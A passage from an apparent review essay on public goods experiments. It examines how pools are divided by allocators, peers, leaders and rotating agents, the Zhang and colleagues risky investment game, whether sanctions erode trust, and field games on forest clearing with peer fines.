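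The researchers varied how freely the allocator could divide the pool. Under the loosest rules, the shares only had to add up to 100%, so the allocator could make it most profitable for each member to contribute everything. Some groups under these rules contributed more than any others. But some allocators used their freedom erratically, and their groups contributed less. A few allocators did not give larger shares to people who had contributed more.

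An earlier experiment in *Allocating a voluntarily provided common-property resource* (Stoddard, Walker and Williams, 2014) compared division by an allocator with equal division and random division. Groups with an allocator produced more than groups under either other rule, even though the allocator could choose only from a restricted set of divisions.

In *Inequality and the Allocation of Collective Goods*, Cox and Stoddard (2023) found that allocators beat equal division whether or not group members were equal, but by less when they were unequal. Groups of four played ten rounds with a multiplier of 2.4. In some groups every member had 10 tokens per round, and in others two members had 15 and two had 5. In a third set, members had equal endowments but one member's tokens were worth three times as much to the pool as another's.

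Allocators often based each member's share of the pool on the percentage of their endowment that the member had given, so someone who gave 5 tokens out of 5 could receive as much as someone who gave 15 out of 15. The poorer member may consider this fair and the richer one unfair. A flood that ruins some households and spares others would create the same disagreement, even if they had all started out equal.

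Dividing the pool costs the members nothing, so every increase in contributions raises their total earnings. The experimenters paid the allocator in the laboratory, but a real group would have to do so itself.

### Members decide one another's shares

In *Fair share and social efficiency* (Dong, Falvey and Luckraz, 2019), the players divide the pool. After seeing all the contributions, each player assigns shares to the others but not to themselves. A player's earnings depend only on what the others assign, so nobody can gain by dividing the pool unfairly. The idea came from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's account of a bonus scheme at an American bank in the 1920s, in which each officer wrote down what share of the bonus pool every colleague deserved.

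Suppose that each player in the worked round controls a quarter of the 96-token pool, or 24 tokens, and divides it in proportion to what the other three gave. Each contributor assigns 12 tokens to each of the other two contributors and nothing to the free rider, who assigns 8 tokens to each contributor. The contributors then receive 32 tokens each and the free rider receives none, as under proportional shares. A player also does worse by giving only part of the endowment than by giving all of it. If the others gave 20 tokens each, a player who gave 10 would receive 16.8 and end the round with 26.8, compared with 32 for giving everything.

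In the experiment in Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), *On a Mechanism that Improves Efficiency and Reduces Inequality*, most players divided the pool roughly in proportion to contributions. Contributions averaged 80% of the endowment over the whole game and 91.6% in the final round, when 82.8% of players contributed their whole endowment. With equal division, contributions in such games typically start at 40% to 60% of the endowment and end at 15% to 25%.

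Contributions held up in the final round, unlike those at Brown, because the division took place after it.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the divider earns as much by assigning shares at random or favouring a friend as by rewarding contributors. The experiment worked because most people chose to divide fairly, but it is uncertain whether neighbours with old quarrels would.

In one experiment in *Behavioural mechanisms of cooperation and coordination* (Dong, 2017), players had to pay to see what others had contributed, and almost half of them gave up money to reward people in proportion to their contributions. In another, groups contained people with different social identities. A few players favoured those who shared their identity, but most still divided the pool by contribution.

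Falvey and colleagues gave members unequal endowments. In the conditions where this arrangement raised earnings above those under equal division, it also reduced inequality. But when judging fairness, rich players gave more weight to the amount people contributed, while poor players gave more weight to the proportion of their endowment that people contributed.

### A leader divides the pool and can keep some of it

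Real groups often have a leader who also benefits from the pool. In *Team Incentives and Leadership*, Drouvelis, Nosenzo and Sefton studied teams of four workers and a leader over ten rounds. Each worker had 10 tokens per round. A token was worth 30 points to a worker who kept it and 60 points to the team if contributed. In some teams the four workers shared the output equally. In others the leader saw what each worker had contributed, chose how much of the output to give each of them and kept the rest.

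*The Team Allocator Game* (Karakostas, Kocher and colleagues, 2021) used the same numbers as the worked example. One player divided the pool among all four and had to contribute all 20 points in every round, so that the experiment measured only how the other three responded. In the equal-division version, one randomly chosen player also had to contribute all 20 points every round.

| Average per round | Drouvelis and colleagues, equal shares | Drouvelis and colleagues, leader divides | Karakostas and colleagues, equal shares | Karakostas and colleagues, leader divides |
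|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of ordinary members | 30% | 76% | 49% | 75% |
| Earnings of an ordinary member | 391 | 430 | 30.0 | 26.5 |
| Earnings of the leader | 300 | 687 | 19.9 | 39.3 |
| Earnings of the whole group | 1,863 | 2,408 | 109.8 | 118.9 |

In the equal-share columns, the "leader" is a player without power. This player just received 300 points in the teams studied by Drouvelis and colleagues, and had to contribute everything in those studied by Karakostas and colleagues.

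Leaders raised contributions by giving larger shares to workers who contributed more. In Drouvelis and colleagues' experiment, workers who gave 9 or 10 tokens received 22% of the team's output on average, and those who gave nothing received 4%. At these rates, each worker would earn 528 points if all four gave everything, and a worker who gave nothing while the other three gave everything would earn 372. With equal division, each worker would earn 600 points if all four gave everything, and the free rider would earn 750.

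Ordinary members gained little or nothing from having a leader. Workers with a leader earned slightly more than those without one, but the difference was not significant. In Karakostas and colleagues' experiment, members contributed about 5 points more under a leader but earned 3.4 points less.

Drouvelis and colleagues also let workers choose how much of the output a leader would control. Before each of three blocks of ten rounds, every worker named a share, and a random draw decided whose choice applied. Among workers with equal productivity, the average share chosen rose from 29% in the first block to 45% in the third, but the most common choice in every block was to give the leader nothing. On average, workers did not gain from having a leader, so they had good reason to hesitate.

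Still, leaders shared far more than simple theories predict. In Karakostas and colleagues' game, a leader who gives up a point reduces the average gap with the other members by 4/3 of a point. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, only a leader with a β of at least 0.75 would share in a one-round game, and their highest estimate of β is 0.6. Yet leaders returned 1.42 points on average for every point a member contributed.

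Some of this generosity was probably strategic. A selfish leader gains by sharing as long as members will contribute again, and leaders did return less towards the end. Contributions rose in the first half of the game and fell in the second.

A leader did not help when the smallest contribution determined the size of the pool, as when one weak stretch of a dyke lets the water in. The average contribution was not significantly different with a leader (10.5 points) than without one (11.2 points).

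### How much of the pool a leader can keep

The leader's cut matters more when chance can destroy the pool. If the leaders in Karakostas and colleagues' game passed on the same proportion of the pool, but the whole pool were lost a quarter of the time, a contributed point would return an average of 1.42 × 0.75, or about 1.07 points, so members would gain little by contributing. Once the probability of loss passed 30%, they would lose on average by contributing. With proportional shares and no leader's cut, a selfish player would keep contributing up to a 37.5% probability of loss.

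This calculation assumes that leaders would not change their behaviour. After a bad year, they might take less to keep the group together, or more because the next pool could fail too. Zhang and colleagues studied leaders' reactions to losses in their experiments.

### The public investment game

In Zhang and colleagues' game, each of the four players starts with 100 units. In every trial they have five seconds to invest between 1 and 20 units in a common pool. Players see their own investment and the total, but not the others' individual investments. They take turns as the agent, who picks one of four cards. A red card triples the pool and a black card halves it.

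The agent then decides how much of the remaining pool to take. The default is an equal quarter, and the agent can take up to 5 units more or less than that, but never less than zero. The other three players split the rest equally.

Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the four cards were red, an important omission because it leaves the odds unclear. Since both wins and losses occurred, one, two or three of the cards were red if the cards decided the outcome fairly.

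| Red cards among the four | Average multiplier | Average return to each member per unit invested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.125 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 0.59 |

On average, the game is a social dilemma in all three cases. But with one red card, the group gains only an eighth of a unit for every unit invested, so there is hardly any reason to want more cooperation. With three red cards, the pool is a better investment than the standard game's pool. Without knowing the odds, it is hard to tell whether players who invested little were free riding or sensibly avoiding a poor gamble.

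The agent also has little power. Suppose that all four players invest 10 units and lose the gamble. The pool falls from 40 units to 20, so an equal share is 5. An agent who takes 2 units leaves 6 for each of the others, and one who takes 8 leaves them 4 each. Even an agent who takes nothing leaves them only 6.7 units each, which is less than the 10 they each invested.

A generous agent of this kind also gives a selfish player no extra reason to invest. If the agent always takes 3 units less than an equal share, the others each receive 1 extra unit however much they invested. After a loss, each invested unit still returns only 0.125 to the player who invested it. Any effect of generosity on investment must therefore come from something other than the immediate payoff, such as gratitude or trust.

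### How agents behaved after a loss

Zhang and colleagues recruited 704 students at Beijing Normal University for three experiments. The first had 528 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 472 of them, in 118 groups. Each group played 40 trials, and each member was the agent in ten of them.

| What the agent took | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the others | 16.4% | 5.0% |
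| The same as the others | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| More than the others | 51.2% | 81.1% |

A minority of agents thus went without so that the others could have more, and did so more often after a loss than after a win. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may feel guilty about a loss because they picked the card, or may want to protect their reputation.

Reputation cannot fully explain why some people take less after a loss. In the third experiment, 111 people played three trials with partners they expected to meet only once, and the experimenters made every gamble fail. After the first loss, 24.3% of the participants took less than the others, 41.4% took the same and 34.2% took more. The participants could see one another, so some may still have cared about appearances, but they had no future earnings to protect. This is good evidence that some people will share a loss they did not intend.

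### Did generous agents raise investment?

Each member was the agent once in every round of four trials. Zhang and colleagues sorted the groups in the first experiment by how their members had behaved in their turns as agent after a loss. They called a player an altruist if the player took less than the others in more than half of those turns, and an individualist if the player took more in over half of them.

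| Type of group | Number of groups | Average investment, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one altruist | 44 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Mixed | 34 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Four individualists | 40 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

These figures leave out what agents invested in their own gambles. By the end, groups with an altruist were investing twice as much as groups of four individualists, although both had started at similar levels.

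The comparison cannot show that the altruists caused the difference, because the players' own behaviour determined their categories. Cooperative people may both invest more and share more after a loss. Causation may also run the other way, since an agent has more reason to be generous when their partners have invested generously. Zhang and colleagues could not rule this out because they classified each player from the same 40 trials in which they measured investment.

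The altruists' own investments are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If a group had one altruist and the other three members invested only as much as individualists did, the altruist would have had to invest about 17 of the possible 20 units to produce the average of 6.9. The other members probably also invested more than individualists did, perhaps because they were more cooperative people or because they were responding to the altruist.

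### Replacing a player

To test for causation, Zhang and colleagues replaced one member of each group with a confederate, who followed instructions for another 40 trials. Every confederate invested 11 units per trial. After a loss, generous confederates took 3 units less than an equal share and selfish ones took 3 units more.

The clearest test used the 40 groups of four individualists. The researchers replaced the most selfish member of each group with a confederate, randomly chosen to be generous or selfish. When the confederate was the agent, the real players invested an average of 4.8 units in the generous one and 3.4 in the selfish one. The difference was significant in four of the ten rounds, but barely, with p-values between 0.036 and 0.049. One or two such results could easily arise by chance in ten tests, though the generous confederate received more in every round.

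The kind of confederate did not affect investment when one of the real players was the agent. The generous confederate was the agent in only one trial in four, so the average gain over the whole session was roughly a third of a unit per trial. One generous person in a selfish group therefore raised investment slightly on their own turns but did not make the rest of the group more cooperative.

The generous confederate may have made other agents less selfish, however. In groups with a generous confederate, the gap between what the real agents took and what the others received after a loss shrank from 2.5 units in the first half of the session to 1.7 in the second. The gap did not change significantly in groups with a selfish confederate.

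In the 44 groups with an altruist, the experimenters replaced the most altruistic member with a selfish confederate. Investment in the newcomer fell from 7.5 units to 5.1 over the session, but the remaining players kept investing as much as before in one another. Zhang and colleagues think that 40 trials of good experience had created lasting trust. It is at least as likely that these players were cooperative to begin with, in which case the altruist may not have been the reason they invested so much.

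### Building the environment in advance

The second experiment randomly assigned 65 people to one of two environments, each with three computer-controlled partners whom the participants believed to be real. One environment included an altruist, and the other had three individualists. The computer copied the partners' behaviour from players in the first experiment.

Participants in both environments invested about 7 units at first. By the last round, those playing with an altruist invested 5.3 units and the others 3.5. Zhang and colleagues report significant differences in the last three rounds, but their p-values come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.046, 0.034 and 0.056, so the evidence is weak.

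Random assignment prevents players from sorting themselves, but the way the researchers chose the partners partly reintroduces the problem. They took all three partners in the altruist environment from a group with an altruist, and all three in the other environment from a group of individualists. Groups with an altruist had invested much more, so participants with an altruist probably also had partners who put more into the pool. If the partners invested the average for their type of group, the three together put in about 22 units per trial, compared with 14 in the other environment. Participants saw the size of the pool and could have been responding to that, as conditional cooperators do in games without an agent.

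The results fit this explanation. Participants invested slightly more in the altruist than in the selfish agents in the middle of the game, but this difference disappeared by the last two rounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the altruist's good influence had spread to the selfish agents. However, people who were matching the size of the pool would also have treated all the agents alike. Separating the two explanations would have required partners who invested the same amounts in both environments.

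### One meeting with a generous agent

In the third experiment, participants were the agent in the first and third trials. In the second trial, a confederate was the agent, lost the gamble and took less than the others. Participants' investments rose significantly, from 8.2 units in the first trial to 9.2 in the third.

No group met a fair or selfish agent in the second trial, so the experiment cannot show that generosity caused the rise. Participants may instead have become more comfortable with the game, or felt that a win was due after two losses. The measurements are also an odd test of trust in an agent, because in both trials the participants were about to divide the pool themselves.

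Zhang and colleagues considered whether participants invested more because they had realised how much an agent could take. They found that participants divided the pool in much the same way in both trials, which is evidence against that explanation but not the others.

### Generous agents compared with sanctions

Zhang and colleagues call their arrangement a better alternative to sanctions when the pool is at risk, but they did not test punishment, exclusion or a pool that was safe from loss. They also had no group in which a rule split the pool equally without an agent, so their experiments cannot show whether having an agent raised investment.

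The overall pattern suggests it may not have. Across all 118 groups, average investment fell from 7.6 units in the first round to 5.0 in the tenth, or from 38% to 25% of the maximum. That is close to the usual decline in games with equal division and no remedy. The comparison is rough, because players in those games can usually choose to give nothing and know exactly what the pool will return.

Xiao and Kunreuther's experiment is better evidence for sanctions under risk than these experiments are for generous agents. In their game with chance, letting only investors punish raised investment by 29 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' game, replacing a selfish confederate with a generous one raised investment by about 7% of the maximum, and only in the confederate's turns. The two games differ in many ways, including whether contributions could prevent the loss, so these figures do not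 show which remedy is stronger.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that nobody can take revenge in their game, because the agent cannot single anyone out. But players can still retaliate by investing less, as they did when a selfish newcomer was in charge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents may benefit from a generous agent's reputation, which is a form of second-order free riding.

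A generous agent avoids the cost of fines, but Zhang and colleagues report how much people invested, not what the groups earned. The value of the extra investment depends on the odds, which they do not report. If two cards were red, the gap of 3.5 units between the most and least cooperative groups would be worth an average of 2.6 units per player per trial. If only one was red, it would be worth about 0.4 units.

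The arrangement may be most useful where nobody can see who contributed. Leaders and peers need that information to reward people, and Grechenig and colleagues found that members who punish on poor information punish many contributors by mistake. An agent can share a loss without knowing who contributed. But such an agent is hard to find, since only about one in six decisions after a loss was generous. A group could try to elect a generous agent or replace a selfish one, but Zhang and colleagues had the players take turns in the role.

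A direct test would randomly assign groups to equal division, a rotating agent or fines, with the same known odds of loss, and repeat all three with a pool that cannot shrink. If agents are a better remedy than fines under risk, groups with an agent should earn more than groups with fines when the pool can shrink, and their advantage should be smaller when it cannot.

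## Does loss of trust weaken sanctions under risk?

The case that Zhang and colleagues make against using sanctions when chance can destroy the pool comes down to four claims:

1. Random loss destroys trust between group members.
2. Sanctions lower trust further.
3. Sanctions are too weak to restore cooperation in a group with so little trust.
4. A group that has lost part of its resources has less to spend on punishment, so punishment will be rare and weak.

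The first three claims depend on one another. If random loss leaves trust intact, for example, then trust is the same with or without risk when sanctions begin, and it cannot explain why sanctions would work less well under risk. The fourth claim could be true even if group members trust each other completely.

### Random loss and trust

Zhang and colleagues support the first claim with evidence about cooperation rather than trust. They cite four papers to show that risk lowers cooperation, but one of them, by Levati and Morone, found no significant difference between a risky and a certain return. Even where contributions fall, caution can explain the drop without any loss of trust. Four experiments described earlier compared players' expectations of one another with and without risk, and only one, by Levati, Morone and Fiore, found a difference.

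Trust might still fall in a group that has just lost its pool, but no experiment seems to have measured it at that point.

### What happens when a sanction ends

While a sanction is in force, people contribute partly to avoid it, so their contributions are a poor measure of trust. *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) addressed this with a design called "Removing The Sanction". Some participants play a social dilemma with a penalty for free riding and then play it again without the penalty, while a control group never has a penalty. Both groups face the same game the second time, so any difference between them must come from their earlier experience.

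The researchers expected the penalty to leave people less trusting after it ended because of how people explain one another's behaviour. A villager who sees the neighbours clearing the canal may conclude that they care about the village. If the village fines people who stay at home, the neighbours might be working only to avoid the fine, so their work is weaker evidence of goodwill. When the fine ends, the villager expects less from them. Van der Weele (2007), in *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems*, similarly argues that people may take a high sanction as a sign that selfishness is the norm.

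In all three of Mulder and colleagues' experiments, participants who had experienced a sanction trusted their group less than participants who had not. The researchers defined trust as the belief that other members were internally motivated to cooperate. Participants received no information about what the others had contributed, so they lost trust without seeing anyone free ride.

The effect on cooperation was less general. Sanctioned participants did not contribute less than the control group overall, but they contributed less when trust had been high at the start.

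In 2014 Irwin, Mulder and Simpson compared punishments with rewards. A reward, like a fine, is an outside reason to contribute, so it could cast the same doubt on people's motives. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) count this experiment among those in which punishment undermined trust. Robbins (2016) cites it for the view that such constraints raise trust in the short run but undermine it later, and contrasts this with a view common in economics and political science, that constraints help people establish trust.

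### Does lost trust explain the fall in cooperation?

In *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) suspected that cooperation would suffer more if people could see what others gave. Their first experiment had 160 students in Hong Kong, in groups of four with 10 points each per round and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. For the first five rounds, anyone who gave fewer than 5 points lost 6 points in some groups, while the highest contributor received a 6-point bonus in others. Everyone then played five more rounds without these rules.

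Contributions in these groups fell from 5.6 points to 3.9, while the control groups gave 5.3 points in the second half. This is the clearest evidence that ending a sanction can leave a group worse off than never having one. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure trust in this experiment.

The second experiment involved 128 people in the United States. Participants imagined translating web pages at home for a shared project and decided how many of 10 working hours to give it each day. Hours on the project earned double, but the four team members split the pay. In the second of three simulated weeks, some teams faced a 25-hour fine for the lowest contributor on a randomly chosen day, some had a 25-hour bonus for the highest, and some received an email from their supervisor appealing to their sense of the group. The fine and the bonus ended before the third week.

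At the end of the second week, participants rated five statements from 1 to 7. One was that they could trust the others to put in their share of hours. Another, which counted against trust, was that the others were taking advantage of them.

| Team | Hours per day, week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Trust after week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine in week 2 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Bonus in week 2 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
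| Appeal in week 2 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Control | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Members of teams with a fine or a bonus gave more hours than members of control teams but trusted each other less, as one would expect if they attributed the extra hours to the incentive. However, the evidence for lower trust is weaker than it looks, because Chen and colleagues compared the sanctioned teams with the appeal and control teams combined, and the appeal teams had the highest trust. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference in trust between the sanctioned and control teams alone would not be significant (p of about 0.13).

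The rules themselves may also have caused resentment. Whoever gave the least had to pay a fine, and if several members tied for last, they all had to pay. Taken literally, this means all four members would have paid if each had given 10 hours.

Chen and colleagues tested whether trust explained later cooperation by checking whether the type of team predicted hours in week 3, whether it predicted trust, and whether its effect on hours disappeared after they allowed for trust. The effect did disappear, which is the usual sign that trust carries it. But the differences between teams in week 3 came almost entirely from the appeal. Sanctioned teams gave 3.07 hours on average and control teams 3.03, so there was no drop in cooperation from sanctions for trust to explain. The analysis is better evidence that an appeal keeps people cooperating by sustaining trust, which is also how Chen and colleagues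 interpret it.

Mizuno and Shimizu tried to repeat the Hong Kong result with punishment alone. They registered their prediction in advance and ran the experiment online with 200 students in Japan. The students played in groups of four, and each had 20 points per round. For the first five rounds, anyone in the punishment groups who gave fewer than 10 points lost 12. Members of those groups gave an average of 14.1 points with the penalty and 7.7 after it ended, compared with 8.5 and 5.7 in the control groups.

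| Experiment | Share of endowment given after the sanction ended | Control groups at the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong | 39% | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues, United States | 31% | 30% |
| Mizuno and Shimizu, Japan | 38% | 29% |

An earlier experiment by Mizuno and Shimizu, which began with five rounds without punishment, also found no lasting harm. They suggest that the control groups in the later experiment may have given too little for any harm to show. This fits Mulder and colleagues' finding about initial trust, since the damage appeared in Hong Kong, where groups without sanctions were still giving half their money. Punishment may also teach people that free riding is wrong, which could offset the loss of trust.

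### A fine that changes only expectations

In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) tested whether a fine changes expectations when it does not change incentives. Each of 124 students at Leiden University had 10 chips and believed they were in a group of four that would share a bonus if it contributed at least 30 chips. For some participants, each chip they kept was worth 1 guilder. For others, it was worth 1.25 guilders but the experimenter took 0.25 as a fine, so both versions paid the same.

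Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the group's chances of winning the bonus in a future round. If that round had no fine, those who had just experienced a fine put the chances at 3.6, compared with 4.3 for the others. If it had a fine, the ratings were 4.3 and 5.4 respectively. Experiencing a fine therefore made people more pessimistic about the group in both cases, although both sets of participants had contributed similar amounts. The question was about the group's success, which depends only partly on trust.

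The experiment also hints at how a group reacts to a bad outcome. The researchers told some participants that their group had missed the target, regardless of what they had contributed. These participants rated the group's chances without a fine at 3.4, while those told that it had succeeded rated them at 4.3. Among participants who had not yet had a fine, support for introducing one was also higher after failure (4.3 out of 7) than after success (3.6).

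Members are to blame for a missed target but not for a flood, so the result does not show that random loss lowers trust. The result may still apply where contributions are hidden and members mistake bad luck for free riding. A loss could then make people more pessimistic about one another and more willing to adopt sanctions.

### Trust while the sanction lasts

Participants in both versions of the Leiden experiment thought that a fine would improve the group's chances. *Punishing free riders* (Shinada and Yamagishi, 2007) measured this reassurance directly. In its first experiment, 157 students in Japan each received 800 yen and decided once how much to give to two other players. Depending on the treatment, fines could apply to nobody, only the participant, or all three players. A fine took half of what the player had kept.

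| Who could be fined | Average contribution (yen) | What players thought the others gave (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 240 | 274 |
| Only the participant | 346 | 329 |
| All three players | 435 | 401 |

Threatening the participant with a sanction raised contributions by 106 yen, and threatening the others as well raised them by another 90 yen. Shinada and Yamagishi attribute the second increase to people who are willing to give if others do, since a sanction on the others reassures them that they will not be the only ones giving.

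Players stated their expectations after deciding, so their own choices may have influenced their answers. Players who were the only ones facing a fine expected more from the others than players in the game without fines did, even though the others had no more reason to give. The cleanest measure of reassurance is therefore the rise from 329 to 401 yen.

Zhang and colleagues overlook that a sanction can make people less confident that others would contribute voluntarily, yet more confident that they will contribute. While the sanction lasts, this second belief reassures contributors that they won't be exploited. Loss of trust becomes a problem when the sanction ends, fails, or can be evaded.

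### Do sanctions need trust?

The third claim has evidence on both sides. In experiments from 1986 and 1988, Yamagishi let members of four-person groups pay into a penalty fund, which punished whoever contributed least. Distrustful people gained the most. They may want to cooperate but hold back for fear of exploitation, and a penalty reduces that fear. People who already trust one another need less reassurance.

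In the 1988 version, with 48 groups in the United States, Americans trusted others more than Japanese participants had and cooperated more when there were no sanctions. Yamagishi had also predicted that the two nationalities would pay different amounts towards the sanctioning system, but the amounts did not differ.

Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing countries. They combined 83 studies based on Fehr and Gächter's design, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. They measured trust with surveys asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. Since most participants were students, they estimated each country's answer for people aged about 21.

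Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations on average, and by more in countries with higher trust. The link with trust remained after they controlled for the length of the game, national wealth, democracy and several other differences. They suggest that people in high-trust societies see a fine as an attempt to uphold a shared norm, so free riders feel guilty and contribute more. Where trust is low, a fine may cause anger and revenge instead.

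The individual countries show how loose the link is.

| Country | Young adults who say most people can be trusted (estimate) | Effect of punishment on contributions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 4% | 0.33 |
| Israel | 25% | 1.03 |
| Greece | 26% | −0.16 |
| Russia | 28% | 0.03 |
| United States | 30% | 0.81 |
| Netherlands | 53% | 1.76 |
| Saudi Arabia | 53% | −0.15 |
| Denmark | 83% | 1.12 |

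Trust alone explained 11% of the variation between results. Twelve of the 18 countries had only one result each, while the United States and Britain had 15 each. If each country counts once, the correlation between trust and the effect of punishment is about 0.41, just short of significance (p ≈ 0.09). Balliet and Van Lange also think the causation may run both ways, since effective punishment can make people more trusting.

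The two findings may be compatible because the sanctions worked differently. Players in the studies that Balliet and Van Lange combined chose whom to punish, which allows revenge and antisocial punishment. Yamagishi's fund punished the lowest contributor by rule. Low trust could therefore make fines between members less effective and a common penalty fund more valuable. One finding also compares people within a country, while the other compares countries. Distrustful people within a country may gain from sanctions even if distrustful countries use them badly.

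Neither finding shows what happens when trust falls because of a recent disaster. A country's level of trust develops over many years and is correlated with wealth, equality and many other factors. Losing a shared pool by chance does not give Danes the habits or institutions of a low-trust country.

### How much trust is left to lose

In Mulder and colleagues' removal experiments, sanctions undermined cooperation when trust was initially high, which is a problem for the idea that risk and sanctions together do more damage. If members of a group would freely give 10 tokens each, but the risk of loss reduces this to 4, a sanction that destroyed all remaining goodwill would reduce contributions by 4 tokens per member once it ended, rather than 10. If risk does destroy trust, sanctions have less to undermine, and Yamagishi's results suggest that they may be especially useful.

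Low trust can still cause harm when people have another way to act selfishly. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) studied this situation in *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*. The sanction failed especially when people did not expect others to cooperate, and in that case it left the group worse off. For instance, households fined for missing canal work might turn up but take more water at night.

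Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006), in *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, report that sanctions can lead people to selfish behaviour they had not considered before. They add that the harm depends on how much people trust the other members and the authority imposing the sanction. Distrust is therefore a good reason to expect sanctions to fail if they leave loopholes, but a weak reason if they cover every way of free riding.

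### Paying for punishment after a loss

The fourth claim is true in the extreme case where contributors put in everything and lose the whole pool, which leaves them nothing from the round to pay for punishment. But a small reserve would be enough. If each token spent on punishment took three from the target, the 14-token fine that deters a selfish, risk-neutral player at a 25% chance of loss would cost the contributors about 4.7 tokens in total, or 1.6 each. They would be unable to afford this only if they had almost no savings or had to punish repeatedly.

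No experiment seems to have tested this with random losses. In a related experiment, described in *Carry a big stick*, one person trusts another with money and can pay to punish a poor return. The researchers varied how much money each person started with. They reasoned that a rich investor can threaten serious damage to a poorer partner, while a poor investor's threat is less credible. After a total loss, the free rider is richer than the contributors, so by the same reasoning their threat is weakest when they have the most reason to be angry.

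Contributors who could no longer punish would also be in much the same position as participants whose sanction the experimenters had removed. If members had given only because they feared a fine, contributions could collapse after the disaster. This is the most plausible way that risk and loss of trust could together weaken sanctions. A group could guard against it by paying into a penalty fund in advance and keeping that fund separate from the resource at risk.

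### Trust or unclear blame?

Xiao and Kunreuther attributed weaker punishment under chance to uncertainty about blame. This explanation fits their results better than loss of trust does, because punishment, when used, still tended to raise later investment. But they did not measure trust, so they could not rule out a loss of trust.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing four kinds of group, with and without punishment and with and without random loss. In groups with a 25% chance of losing the pool, raising the multiplier in the worked game from 1.6 to about 2.13 would keep the average incentive to free ride the same as in the groups without random loss. Players would see every contribution, so they would not mistake bad luck for free riding.

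All groups would play one round without punishment at the start and another at the end. Before each of these rounds, players would guess what the others would give, and the experimenters would pay them for accuracy. Because nobody could be fined in those rounds, the guesses would measure trust rather than confidence in the fines. The experimenters would also ask for a guess right after a loss. Players would pay for punishment from a separate budget, so that contributors with little money could still punish others.

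| Risky game compared with the safe game | If lost trust weakens sanctions | If unclear blame weakens sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected contributions when nobody can punish | Lower, especially after a loss | About the same |
| How often contributors punish free riders | About the same | Lower |
| How much a fined free rider gives next time | Less | About the same |

The guesses would matter most, because distrust might also discourage punishment if contributors doubted that others would join in punishing. Another set of groups in the risky game could agree before the first round on how much each member should give. If punishment is weaker under risk because blame is unclear, the agreement should bring it back to its level in the safe game, even if players trust each other no more than before. To test whether poverty affects punishment, a further set of groups could pay for it out of what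 they had left after the loss.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because the result depends on whether punishment raises contributions by less in the risky game than in the safe one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one standard deviation between those two effects, the researchers would need about 31 groups of each of the four main kinds, or roughly 500 people. Detecting a gap half that size would take about 2,000 people.

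## Evidence from people who depend on shared resources

Most of the players so far were students or online volunteers, whose living did not depend on the pool. In framed field experiments, researchers run such games with farmers, fishers and forest users and present the choices as decisions about a resource those people share. As in the laboratory, letting members fine each other discourages free riding, but the fines often fall on cooperators. In both settings, people also contribute less when the return on the common fund can be lost by chance. No field experiment seems to have combined punishment with random loss.

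### Forest users who could fine one another

Angelsen and Naime (2024), in *The mixed impacts of peer punishments on common-pool resources*, report a game with 720 smallholders in Brazil, Indonesia and Peru. Groups of six shared 60 plots of forest, which the experimenters restored after every round, and each player chose how many plots to clear. Players earned 10 points for each plot they cleared, and every member of the group earned 4 points for each plot left standing, as if an outside body were paying the village to conserve the forest. In half of the groups, each player could clear up to six plots, so each member earned 240 points a round if nobody cleared any and 156 if everyone cleared six.

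The game began with six rounds without sanctions. In a later stage, players could see what each of the others had cleared and could spend 10 points to take 30 from someone. Each player knew the others only by a letter, and they could not talk.

Groups imposed an average of 2.4 fines per round. About 64% went to people who had cleared more than the group's average and 36% to people who had cleared less. Angelsen and Naime count fines on people who cleared less than average as antisocial, regardless of the punisher's own behavior. Random fines would have hit low clearers roughly half the time, so players were only slightly better than chance at targeting high clearers.

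| Behaviour in the first stage | Mainly fined high clearers | Mainly fined low clearers | Never fined anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared less than average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| Cleared more than average | 17.5% | 10.3% | 18.2% |

Only about a quarter of the players both held back from clearing and punished those who did not. Another 40% never paid to fine anyone, and 17.5% punished others for doing what they had done themselves.

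Players fined once for clearing more than average cleared about one plot fewer in the next round, while those fined once for clearing less than average cleared about 0.6 plots more. A fine costs the group 40 points in total, and leaving a plot standing adds 14 (24 for the group minus the 10 forgone by the person who would have cleared it). Even when a fine leads someone to clear one plot fewer, the change therefore has to last three rounds for the group to recover the 40 points.

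*Enforcement and inequality in collective PES to reduce tropical deforestation* (Naime, Angelsen and colleagues, 2022) reports earnings from the same project that fit this arithmetic. Fines between members reduced free riding but did not raise participants' earnings. Fines from an outside authority, which the researchers tested in a separate stage, gave the strongest and most consistent improvement. Six rounds may be too few for punishment between members to raise earnings, as Gächter, Renner and Sefton's long games suggest.

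Indonesian groups punished about twice as often as the others, with 21.5 fines over the six rounds compared with 10.9 in Brazil and 10.5 in Peru. In Indonesia, the expected fines for clearing one plot more than the average cancelled the 6-point gain. In Brazil and Peru, players still gained by clearing three plots more than the average.

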